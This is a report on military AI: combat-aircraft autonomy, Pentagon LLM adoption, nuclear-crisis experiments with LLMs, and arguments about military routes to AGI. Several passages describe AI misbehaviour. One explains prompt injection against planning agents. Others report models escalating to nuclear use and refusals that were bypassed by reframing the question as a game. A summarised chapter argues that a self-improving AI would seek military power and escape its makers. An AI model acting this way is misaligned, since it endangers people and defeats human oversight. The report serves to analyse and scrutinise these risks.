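Pope and colleagues at Lockheed encountered this fragility while their agent was still in simulation. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. Repeated fifty times a second, these differences sometimes reversed the result of a fight. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places, but that can't remove physical disturbances such as gusts of wind. A common remedy is to vary the simulation at random during training, so that the agent can't depend on one exact version of the world. The team listed this as future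 work, along with giving the agent incomplete information about its opponent.

Real flight also requires limits that the agent cannot break. PHANG-MAN was penalised for flying low, which made low flying less likely but did not rule it out. The version that Lockheed entered in the final never dropped below the 1,000-foot limit in 300 evaluation fights, but a later version did so three times. A 1 percent crash rate may be acceptable in a game, but it is not acceptable in an aircraft with people in it.

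Test teams can put a separate, simpler program between the agent and the controls. It checks each command against fixed limits on altitude, speed, acceleration and distance from other aircraft. When the aircraft nears a limit, the program overrides the agent or hands control back to a pilot. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a large neural network.

These limits also change how well the agent fights. One that learned to win by diving to 1,100 feet loses that move if the floor is 5,000 feet, and it may keep trying to dive below the floor without finding another move. Engineers can retrain it with the real limits in the simulator, but the result will probably be a less aggressive agent. The distance between the aircraft in the ACE flights gives some idea of how much effectiveness is lost. Under the AlphaDogfight formula, damage builds up at 0.4 per second at 2,000 feet,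 compared with 1 at 500 feet. If the aircraft stayed at least 2,000 feet apart, the agent never used the range at which its simulated gun had been most effective.

### Combat beyond visual range

Dogfights are convenient tests, but modern fighters carry missiles that can hit aircraft beyond the pilot's sight. Combat at that distance depends more on sensors and timing than a dogfight does. A pilot has to decide when to use a radar that may reveal the aircraft's position, how close to get before firing, and when to turn away from an incoming missile. The benefit of a choice may take minutes to appear, so an agent that gives almost no weight to a reward ten seconds away would do badly.

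DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, focuses on this kind of combat, which involves several aircraft and uncertain information. Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence AI company, said that Helsing's Centaur agent flew a Gripen E fighter in comparable tests in 2025. These were beyond-visual-range exercises, including one against a real Gripen D. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot on board when to fire.

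Less is publicly known about China's work on autonomous fighters. In 2023, Chinese researchers reported that a small drone flown by AI had beaten another steered by a person on the ground in a close-range dogfight. This account comes from the researchers themselves.

The most recent American claim comes from Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021. The company says its Hivemind software enabled several CCA to fly in formation and carry out joint tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The flight took place on October 26, 2026. Shield AI did not disclose the number or models of the aircraft, as UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes, so it is hard to judge how demanding the exercise was.

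"Beyond visual range" can also have the less impressive meaning that a drone is out of its operator's sight. In December 2025 the US Navy used Hivemind to fly two target drones, and an official praised a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". The drones had the combat task of defending patrol areas on orders from a virtual F/A-18, but the two enemy aircraft were simulated, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

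### The move to production

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters, extends the reach of their sensors and carries additional missiles. Commanders can also send it where they would rather not send a pilot. On June 17, 2026, the U.S. Air Force announced production contracts for the first two types, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, whose prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

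The US Air Force wants more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade, 500 combat-ready by 2032 and about 1,000 in all. It has requested $2.37 billion for the programme for fiscal 2027, more than half of it for research and development.

The AlphaDogfight agents moved the stick and throttle directly, whereas CCA use two layers of software. Flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable and carries out manoeuvres, while mission autonomy software determines how to do the assigned task, such as where to fly to cover a patrol area. The Air Force buys the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, specifies how the two exchange data, so that any approved supplier's software should run on either jet.

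Press reports differ on how many companies are competing to supply mission autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six that can receive software orders over the next six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Of these, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to choose one primary supplier for the first CCA by summer 2027.

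The company counts conflict mostly because the sources count different groups. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) refers to "six other companies", but the six include Anduril and General Atomics. *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (Aviation Week) mentions "three other firms", but Anduril is one of the three. Older counts refer to earlier stages. *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024) reported five in July 2024, and *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts* (Shephard Media) named only Shield AI and RTX in February 2026, when their software was going onto the prototypes.

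The choice may come sooner than the official schedule suggests. On September 28 Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said "We are getting close to our mission autonomy down select", according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. As of early December 2026, no decision appears to be public. The Air Force will pay the winner the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs.

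### What the software decides

In the 2026 tests, people gave general commands and software carried them out. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* reports that in February a person on the ground sent mission-level commands to a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while Collins software carried them out. In October, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, and the software on board worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Having the commander in a nearby fighter is closer to how the Air Force wants to use these aircraft in war.

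The YFQ-44A made the first missile firing in July. In Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, an Anduril executive says that the company's software received a target's position and movement, an operator ordered the aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft fired. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the target was virtual and the missile was inert. In November the YFQ-42 fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

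Turkey and Australia had already fired at real targets. In December 2025, Turkey's Kizilelma drone launched two air-to-air missiles, one of them at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone later that month. The American firings showed that the new aircraft could carry out a human's order to attack, but they were not unusually advanced as weapons tests.

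| Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Set the mission | Receives the order | Decide what the aircraft should do |
| Fly the mission | Chooses and carries out manoeuvres | Supervise and send new orders |
| Choose a target | Receives and processes target data | Order an attack on it |
| Release a weapon | Runs the firing sequence within set limits | Set the limits and authorise the release |

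The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same statement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical weapons programmes, says the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the pilot approves a particular target and the software handles the steps that follow, but they would be much harder to reconcile if the pilot approved only an area and a type of aircraft.

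### Jammed links and the pressure to delegate

A human can authorise a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fire only if the radio link to it works. CCA are meant to operate where a capable enemy will try to jam that link, and even a working link can reveal an aircraft's position to anyone listening. The Air Force therefore has to decide what the aircraft should do when it stops receiving orders.

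The cautious choice is for the aircraft to hold fire and fly home, or to continue with harmless tasks such as scouting. This keeps weapons under human control, but it would let an enemy disarm the aircraft by jamming it, which may be much easier than shooting it down. Crewed fighters could then lose its extra missiles when they most needed them. This vulnerability is the main argument for letting the aircraft finish the fight alone.

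The argument is a good reason to plan for lost links, but it doesn't show that software has to choose the targets. A pilot could approve a specific target while the link still works and let the aircraft continue the attack if the link drops. Ukraine's self-guiding drones already use a simple version of this. The approach works less well in air combat if the approved target escapes and another aircraft appears.

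A pilot could also authorise attacks on any aircraft that matches a description within a certain area for, say, ten minutes. The CCA could then respond to new enemies without a communications link, but its software would pick the individual targets. That would probably make the CCA an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even though a human had set the terms.

Better communications can reduce the pressure to go that far. A narrow beam between a CCA and an F-22 a few miles away is harder to jam than a long-range link to a ground station. But the CCA could lose that link if the two aircraft have to separate or the F-22 is shot down.

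Jamming is also a reason for caution, because an enemy that disrupts the radio link may also be disrupting radar and the signals that identify friendly aircraft. The software would then be acting without human supervision when its information was least reliable, and no one could correct it if it mistook an ally or an airliner for an enemy. The case for delegation is therefore stronger in a major war over open sea, where most civilian traffic has left, than in crowded airspace.

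According to the Air Force's statement on the July firing, the human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". Nobody can guarantee constant control, because jamming can cut the operator's link to the aircraft. Neither that statement nor the June contract announcement explains what a CCA will do when the link fails, and this could change during the aircraft's service life. The jets can already run the firing sequence themselves, so allowing them to fire without a link later might require new software and official approval, but not a new aircraft.

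## General-purpose AI models in military planning and command

Armed forces are buying large language models (LLMs) because one model can do many kinds of staff work. An LLM can draft the order that sends a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) on patrol, summarise the intelligence behind that order and write a short program to check the fuel figures. The aircraft's own software can fly the patrol and run a firing sequence, but it can't write the order. The LLM purchases are the best evidence that military AI is becoming more general as well as more autonomous.

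### One model for many staff jobs

Suppose a brigade has to move 200 trucks across a river before dawn. Intelligence officers read reports on the bridges, engineers work out what each bridge can carry, logistics officers calculate the fuel, and an operations officer turns the results into an order. Each group may have its own software, and someone has to transfer results between programs.

An AI agent can attempt the whole job. A developer gives an LLM the goal in ordinary language and a list of tools, such as a map, a database of bridge reports and a fuel calculator. The model produces either text for the user or a request to run a tool. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. This repeats until the plan is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or steps. If the staff need a calculation that no tool covers,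 the model can often write the code for it.

This loop is not specific to bridges. With a different goal and different tools, the same model could help plan a search for a missing pilot.

The finished plan is hard to check, though. If the agent misreads a bridge's load limit at the start, the route and timetable will also be wrong, but the order may still look professional. When people do this job, an engineer might notice at the handover that the bridge is too weak. If each step has a 98 percent chance of being right, errors are independent and nobody catches them, a 20-step plan has only about a 67 percent chance of being right throughout (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The real figure could be better because agents can recheck their own work.

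An LLM receives both its instructions and its source material as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An enemy could plant an instruction in a document, and a model that reads the document might follow it. Developers call this prompt injection. The damage depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only read databases might produce a bad plan, while one that can also send orders might put the plan into effect.

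### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), asks staff to rebuild each procedure as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than only add AI to existing work. The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, describes its mission as enabling an "SI-First" military, according to Soldier Systems (2026).

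The strategy has seven initial projects, each with one accountable leader. Three of them depend most directly on general-purpose models. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Enterprise Agents develops methods for building agents for office procedures. GenAI.mil is supposed to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models at every level of classification.

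Among Hegseth's other projects, Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with AI, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, but the memo's one-sentence description is too vague to show what anyone is building.

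Agent Network is the project most relevant to generality because it covers both planning campaigns and striking targets, which are very different jobs. The memo doesn't specify which decisions the agents would make and which they would only prepare. Hegseth required users partnered with each project to give an initial demonstration within six months. The network of agents that the Pentagon announced in June fits the description of Agent Network.

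He also required the AI office to arrange for companies' newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A new board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. On its face, that power extends to department policies such as Directive 3000.09, though the memo doesn't mention the directive and it is unclear whether the board would waive it.

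There is a reasonable case for quick updates, because a newer model usually makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces and its developer will have tested it before release. But those tests may not cover the way an army uses the model. An agent that handled bridge reports correctly in March could handle them differently in April after its model is updated, and 30 days leaves little time to check for such changes.

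Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He didn't estimate either risk. His argument is fairly convincing for a program that drafts routine letters, where a mistake may waste an hour's work, but much weaker for an agent in the kill chain. The memo doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

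The strategy also reduces AI companies' control over how the military uses their models. Hegseth told the department to use models without company policies that restrict lawful military uses, and to add "any lawful use" wording to its AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over company restrictions of this kind.

### What people do with GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to figures from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, reported in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the corresponding 1,775 percent increase to the department. The percentage is so large mainly because the count starts in the month the platform opened. The share of staff is more informative.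 The 1.5 million users are about half of the three million people eligible, and Rogelberg puts adoption at just under 50 percent.

Neither number measures how often people use the platform or whether it improves their work, though Hegseth's memo makes usage and mission impact the main basis for future funding. Usage is easier to measure than mission impact, so project managers have an incentive to get people to log in whether or not the platform helps them.

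Much of the known use of generative AI in the armed forces is clerical. According to ChatAI, service members have used AI tools to draft personnel evaluations, medal citations and counselling statements. The Pentagon has also used AI to draft reports to Congress. Even this carries some risk, because Congress relies on those reports to oversee the military and an invented fact could mislead it.

General-purpose models are also moving closer to operations. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on classified networks, which hold intelligence and plans unavailable to unclassified chatbots. A model with that access could help plan a river crossing as well as write a medal citation.

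### Software against battle managers

In 2025, the US Air Force compared software with officers in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, worked through simulated problems with and without software from competing developers. The measures included how quickly each side produced courses of action, how many it produced and whether they would work.

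The software took seconds, compared with minutes for people, and proposed many more options. After an early trial, Air Force officials cautioned that some of its plans were not viable, but they reported better results in later trials.

Having many options is useful only if someone can sort the good ones from the bad. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, checking thirty takes half an hour, which uses up most of the time saved. The officer could check only the few plans the software ranks highest, but then the software would largely determine which plan is chosen.

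The trials are also limited evidence about general-purpose models, because developers built their software for particular battle-management decisions and knew what kind of problem to expect. In a war, the data would be patchier, and an enemy would try to corrupt it. DASH does support the claim that software can speed up one well-defined part of a commander's work.

### LLMs in simulated crises

Researchers have put LLMs in charge of imaginary governments to see how readily they escalate. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, LLMs that are now several generations old ran eight invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and a few runs ended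 in nuclear use. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a number that the models could not see.

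At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

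GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale was 175 in the open-ended games, which would have made it look like the cautious model to a tester who saw only those, but 900 in the games with a deadline. On that scale, 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war.

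Payne thinks this means safety training sets a threshold that pressure can overcome. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because the deadlines came with different crisis stories and he couldn't see how OpenAI trained the model. The deadline also gave the game a known last turn. A player losing on that turn has no reason to fear what happens afterwards, whereas a real government would still face retaliation.

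The scoring encouraged escalation too. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession while its opponent held firm would therefore lose territory automatically. That rule makes the absence of concessions less surprising, but it can't explain why the three models played so differently.

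Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows how far a game's design can determine whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. One of two fictional nations has nuclear weapons, the other can't retaliate, and a launch wins the game outright. The model chooses only the tenth move, after nine rounds of escalation. Launching is the best move in this game, so a model that launches gives little evidence of what it would recommend if millions of deaths counted against launching.

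In the same experiment, several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Military planners often call their work a game or an exercise, so a refusal that depends on the wording of the question is a poor safeguard.

### Consistency across repeated questions

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, avoided the scoring problem by having no winner. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and asked models to choose from a fixed list of actions. They then swapped in different countries and added pressure to the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

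In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, from China's Zhipu. Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

Jensen and colleagues' 1.9 percent is a share of single answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games, which averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games of that length would include it. The scoring, the deadlines and the memory of earlier attacks could account for much of the remaining difference.

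All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, so perfect agreement was unlikely. A less random setting would probably give more consistent answers, but those answers could still be bad. A commander who sees a single recommendation can't tell whether the model would have given a different one a minute later.

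Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the situation was otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues point out that this could be strategically sensible, since states have different forces and doctrines. It could also mean that the models repeat what people write about North Korea, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

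None of the nuclear experiments measured how a model's advice affects a human decision. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let LLMs make nuclear decisions, and seven nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said humans will stay in control of such decisions. A model would more realistically be used to draft three options for a staff officer. The officer might reject a reckless option immediately, or might choose the mildest one without noticing that all three were aggressive.

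Researchers could test how an LLM's advice affects officers' decisions by giving groups of officers the same crisis, with and without that advice. The closest study so far, by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, examined a crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in it as significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. But the study compared models with people, while officers in a real headquarters would work with the models.

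### How the Pentagon checks its AI projects

The GAO's October review shows how well the Pentagon is prepared to manage these risks. The department counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, including projects involving AI agents and automatic target recognition. Because the auditors selected the ten, the answers can't be generalized to all 378 uses.

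KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials told the auditors their teams had identified risks in operational use. This number is hard to interpret, because a careful team should find risks. The other four projects may be safer, or their teams may have looked less carefully.

The four projects that did not align with the responsible-AI tenets and the three with uncertain monitoring are clearer problems. Monitoring is especially important for an agent built on a commercial model, because the model can change every few months while the agent's job stays the same.

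The people meant to help are short of time and staff. A council for sharing solutions to these problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). During that gap, four parts of the Pentagon had difficulties that they thought collaboration could have eased. As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Its AI office told auditors that it was unlikely to fill its vacant posts during a reorganisation.

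GAO and Hegseth disagree about what speeds up adoption. Hegseth's memo presents many existing procedures as obstacles, while GAO thinks testing and staffing help because soldiers will adopt AI more quickly if they can trust it. Each view can be right about different procedures. A duplicate security form probably just wastes time, but a test that finds a dangerous failure before deployment may keep a programme from being cancelled later.

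The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had carried out neither by October 22. Three Democratic senators had written in September that agencies seemed to be putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance.

### Which programmes have become more general

Some defence programmes are becoming more general, mostly those that use an LLM.

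| Programme | Change in autonomy | Change in generality | Where the generality came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's image detectors | Small | Small | Not applicable |
| Maven Smart System | Some, as software proposes more of the plan | Large, since it gained an LLM layer | Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir connected |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Large | Small | Purpose-built software from defence companies |
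| GenAI.mil | Small | Large | Google's Gemini first, with other commercial models |
| Agent Network | Large, if it works as planned | Large, if it works as planned | Probably commercial models |

The CCA is the clearest case of autonomy without much generality. It can do more on its own than a remotely piloted drone, and its software handles several kinds of mission, but all of them involve flying and fighting. GenAI.mil is nearly the opposite, since it has a very wide range of uses but usually acts only when a person prompts it.

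Agent Network would combine the two properties, so it is the programme most worth following. The public evidence so far is mainly a strategy and an announcement. There appears to be no published test of how well its agents plan a campaign or how often officers have to correct them.

Commercial laboratories developed almost all of the general capability visible in these programmes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes industry as leading AI development, and Hegseth's 30-day rule reflects the same view by tying the Pentagon's progress to the companies' release dates. The department adds secret data, connections to military software and permission to use the models in operations. These additions can make a model much more useful to a commander, but they don't necessarily widen the range of tasks it can do.

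This judgement is based only on public information. In his memo, Hegseth also orders faster work on special initiatives in classified annexes, and one of those could involve a government-trained model. Nothing in the unclassified strategy points to a military model that rivals the commercial ones. If a supplier withdrew its LLM, the Pentagon would still have the data and the connections, but it would probably need a replacement from another company.

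## Could AGI grow out of a weapons programme?

Commercial laboratories developed most of the general AI that the Pentagon now uses, but some writers have argued that military systems will grow into AGI. They claim that war rewards machines that can handle any situation, because an enemy keeps creating new situations. They also claim that states will pay for such machines whether or not anybody can profit from them, and that rivalry discourages the caution that might otherwise slow the work.

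Each claim is at least partly true, but even together they don't explain how a weapon that keeps getting better at its own task would become able to do other tasks.

### Early versions of the argument

An early version of this idea appears in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), in a passage that Turchin and Denkenberger translate in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. A character predicts that once nuclear bombs can't get much better, each superpower will try to improve its commanders' thinking. Human brains can't be upgraded, so both sides will build strategic computers. A chess machine that sees ten moves ahead beats one that sees eight or nine, so each side will have to keep enlarging its computer. Parliaments will lose control, because a debate over funding gives the rival time to get ahead.

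*Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud, contains one of the earliest known uses of the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud defined it partly by its military value, as systems that would reason with general knowledge and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle.

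Gubrud thought people were the limit on the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. They get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A state that replaced them with computers could order its war machine into action "without delay or resistance".

This explains why armed forces would want AGI, but not how a weapons programme would produce it. Gubrud expected the general growth of computing power to let computers match human brains within a few decades. He predicted that the US military would sponsor much of the research behind the technological revolution, but he was writing mainly about nanotechnology. He also thought that, without a compelling threat, sceptics would prevail and nanotechnology would have to prove its worth through immediate benefits. That is a good reason to doubt that states will generously fund a distant and uncertain technology.

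In their chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger mainly argue that a self-improving AI with far-reaching goals, even benevolent ones, would seek military power because rival AIs, governments or its own creators might stop it. The advanced AI in this scenario exists before it seeks military power, so their argument does not support the idea that weapons turn into AGI.

Turchin and Denkenberger's second argument starts with armed forces. Militaries already use narrow AI in drones, and they will gradually use it for logistics, targeting and strategic planning too, until defence organisations "converge into AI". Turchin and Denkenberger also think a military project would have an advantage over its competitors, because military owners would be the most willing to help an AI gain power. An AI that rebels against its makers has to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping favours a small,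 agile program that watches the outside world, while self-improvement favours a larger program that spends a long time working on itself. An AI whose owners help it avoids this conflict.

The point about cooperation is plausible, but it also applies to companies, whose engineers help their models improve and don't need to want world domination to do it. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that companies and universities were leading AI development when they wrote, and that militaries have rarely invested in fundamental science. But they claim that militaries can seize a promising line of research and speed it up enormously, as they did with nuclear, rocket and computer technology in the 1940s.

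### Whether combat skills transfer to other tasks

Lem's chess machine illustrates the gap in the argument well. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) uses chess to explain narrow AI. IBM's Deep Blue could beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else. If IBM had made it look further ahead, it would have played better chess but still couldn't have planned a rail timetable.

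The dogfighting agents have the same limitation. Lockheed's agent cannot take text or photographs as input. Engineers could retrain it to use missiles or fly with a wingman, and its existing skills might help. But they would have to design each new task, and the result would still be a program for air combat.

Image detectors transfer somewhat better. A network trained to find trucks has learned to pick out edges, corners and textures, which are useful for finding almost anything. Developers can keep the layers that detect these features, retrain the rest on pictures of boats, and get a good boat detector from far fewer labelled images than they would need starting from scratch. But a detector that finds both trucks and boats still can't decide whether to attack them. Transfer can also fail within a single task, as Maven's poor results on tanks in snow showed.

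Learning methods are easier to reuse for new tasks than trained programs are. The algorithm behind Lockheed's agent, for example, can also train a robot arm. Military research could therefore speed up AGI by improving a method that other people then use, without the weapon itself becoming general.

A more promising route would be to train a single agent on war as a whole, in a simulated campaign where it has to read reports, bargain with allies, mislead the enemy, keep trucks running and decide when to retreat. An agent that did all of this as well as good officers might come close to AGI. The simulation would be hard to build, because developers would have to model how a mayor reacts to an occupying army as well as how a missile flies. They would also have little reason to start with an untrained network when LLMs can already use language and have a great deal of general knowledge. If they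 started with an LLM, much of the agent's generality would again come from a commercial laboratory.

### Why weapons buyers want predictable machines

War rewards adaptability, but an army can get it by combining specialised machines with people. A missile may fly for only a few minutes before it destroys itself, and making it able to write a supply plan would add to its price without making it more likely to hit its target. The largest general models also run in data centres, which an aircraft can't reach when its communications are jammed. Demand for general AI is therefore strongest in headquarters, where staff do many kinds of work and usually have some time to check the results.

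Commanders also need to know what a weapon will do. Infantry advancing behind an artillery barrage have to trust that the shells will land in front of them, so a gun that sometimes chose its own target, even cleverly, would be worse than an ordinary one.

Testing is much easier when a machine has one job. Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 percent confident that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.001, that chance drops to 5 percent at an n of about 3,000, so the weapon has to pass that many trials without a failure, under conditions that represent its real use. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and jamming, have 1,024 combinations, and getting the same assurance for each combination would take about 3 million trials. Simulation can supply many of these trials, but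 nobody can list every condition for a machine meant to handle any situation.

Rivalry could weaken this preference for predictable weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest to reach AGI first could become a race to the bottom on safety. Hegseth's strategy memo suggests that this pressure is real, since it ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment.

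But rivalry also gives armies a selfish reason for caution, because a drone that falls for decoys or attacks its own side helps the enemy. Less caution also mainly changes how fast a programme moves, rather than what it builds. If officials rush a programme to build a better dogfighting agent, they will probably get a poorly tested one. Haste would matter much more in a programme already building general systems, such as the Pentagon's planned network of AI agents.

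### The Strategic Computing programme

The closest precedent for a military route to AGI is DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993. It spent about $1 billion to advance "machine intelligence", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. The main history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned but later stopped supporting. One official feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

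According to Roland and Shiman, Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, conceived the programme as a source of patronage for his fellow computer scientists. To win the armed services' support, DARPA added a military application for each: a "pilot's associate" for Air Force fighter pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. Planners drew the programme as a pyramid, in which advances in chips and computer design would support better AI, which would in turn support the applications.

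Much of the AI work used expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. For example, a program might have a rule to warn of engine failure if oil pressure falls while engine temperature rises. DARPA hoped for a generic expert system, a reasoning program that could work in any field once given that field's rules.

This was a serious attempt to get from military applications to something more general, but it didn't succeed. Roland and Shiman call one part of their chapter on it "The Failure to Connect". A shared reasoning program still needs knowledge to reason with, and rules about enemy fighters don't help with following a muddy track. People had to write new rules for each field and try to anticipate every situation.

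The applications also led researchers toward narrow solutions. A contractor who has to show officials by a fixed date that a vehicle can follow a road has good reason to tune the vehicle to that road, even if this does little to help it follow others. Roland and Shiman call this problem "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

The programme achieved more in computer hardware. It supported the Connection Machine, which used thousands of simple processors at once, and a service that let researchers share the cost of making experimental chips. Its veterans still disagreed about its goals and achievements when Roland and Shiman interviewed them, though most thought it had made a historic contribution to computing. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what the money might have done for computer networking, given that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period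 with almost no funding.

The AI probably fell short mostly because, as the writer Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI*, his review of the book, many of the goals came too early and ran into bottlenecks that no management could have removed. Computers in the 1980s were far too slow for the methods behind today's LLMs. Unstable leadership probably made things worse. DARPA had seven directors during the programme, one of them acting, and it reorganised its computing offices more than once.

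Strategic Computing shows that a state sometimes funds machine intelligence for a decade without expecting a profit. It is weaker evidence that such programmes always fail, because a new one would have much better methods and hardware. But a new programme would still have to satisfy its military customers, and machines that do one visible thing well would still have an advantage in demonstrations.

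### How many AGI projects had military links

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every active project that aimed at AGI and found 45. Few had military connections, and most of those that did were American academic groups with military funding.

Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with a wider search and found 72 projects. Nine had identifiable military connections, compared with ten when they applied the new method to 2017. They counted any link, including military funding for basic research with no planned application, so nine is a generous count of military interest in AGI. Two other projects had no military connection, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the remaining 61 had one, so the number of links may be higher.

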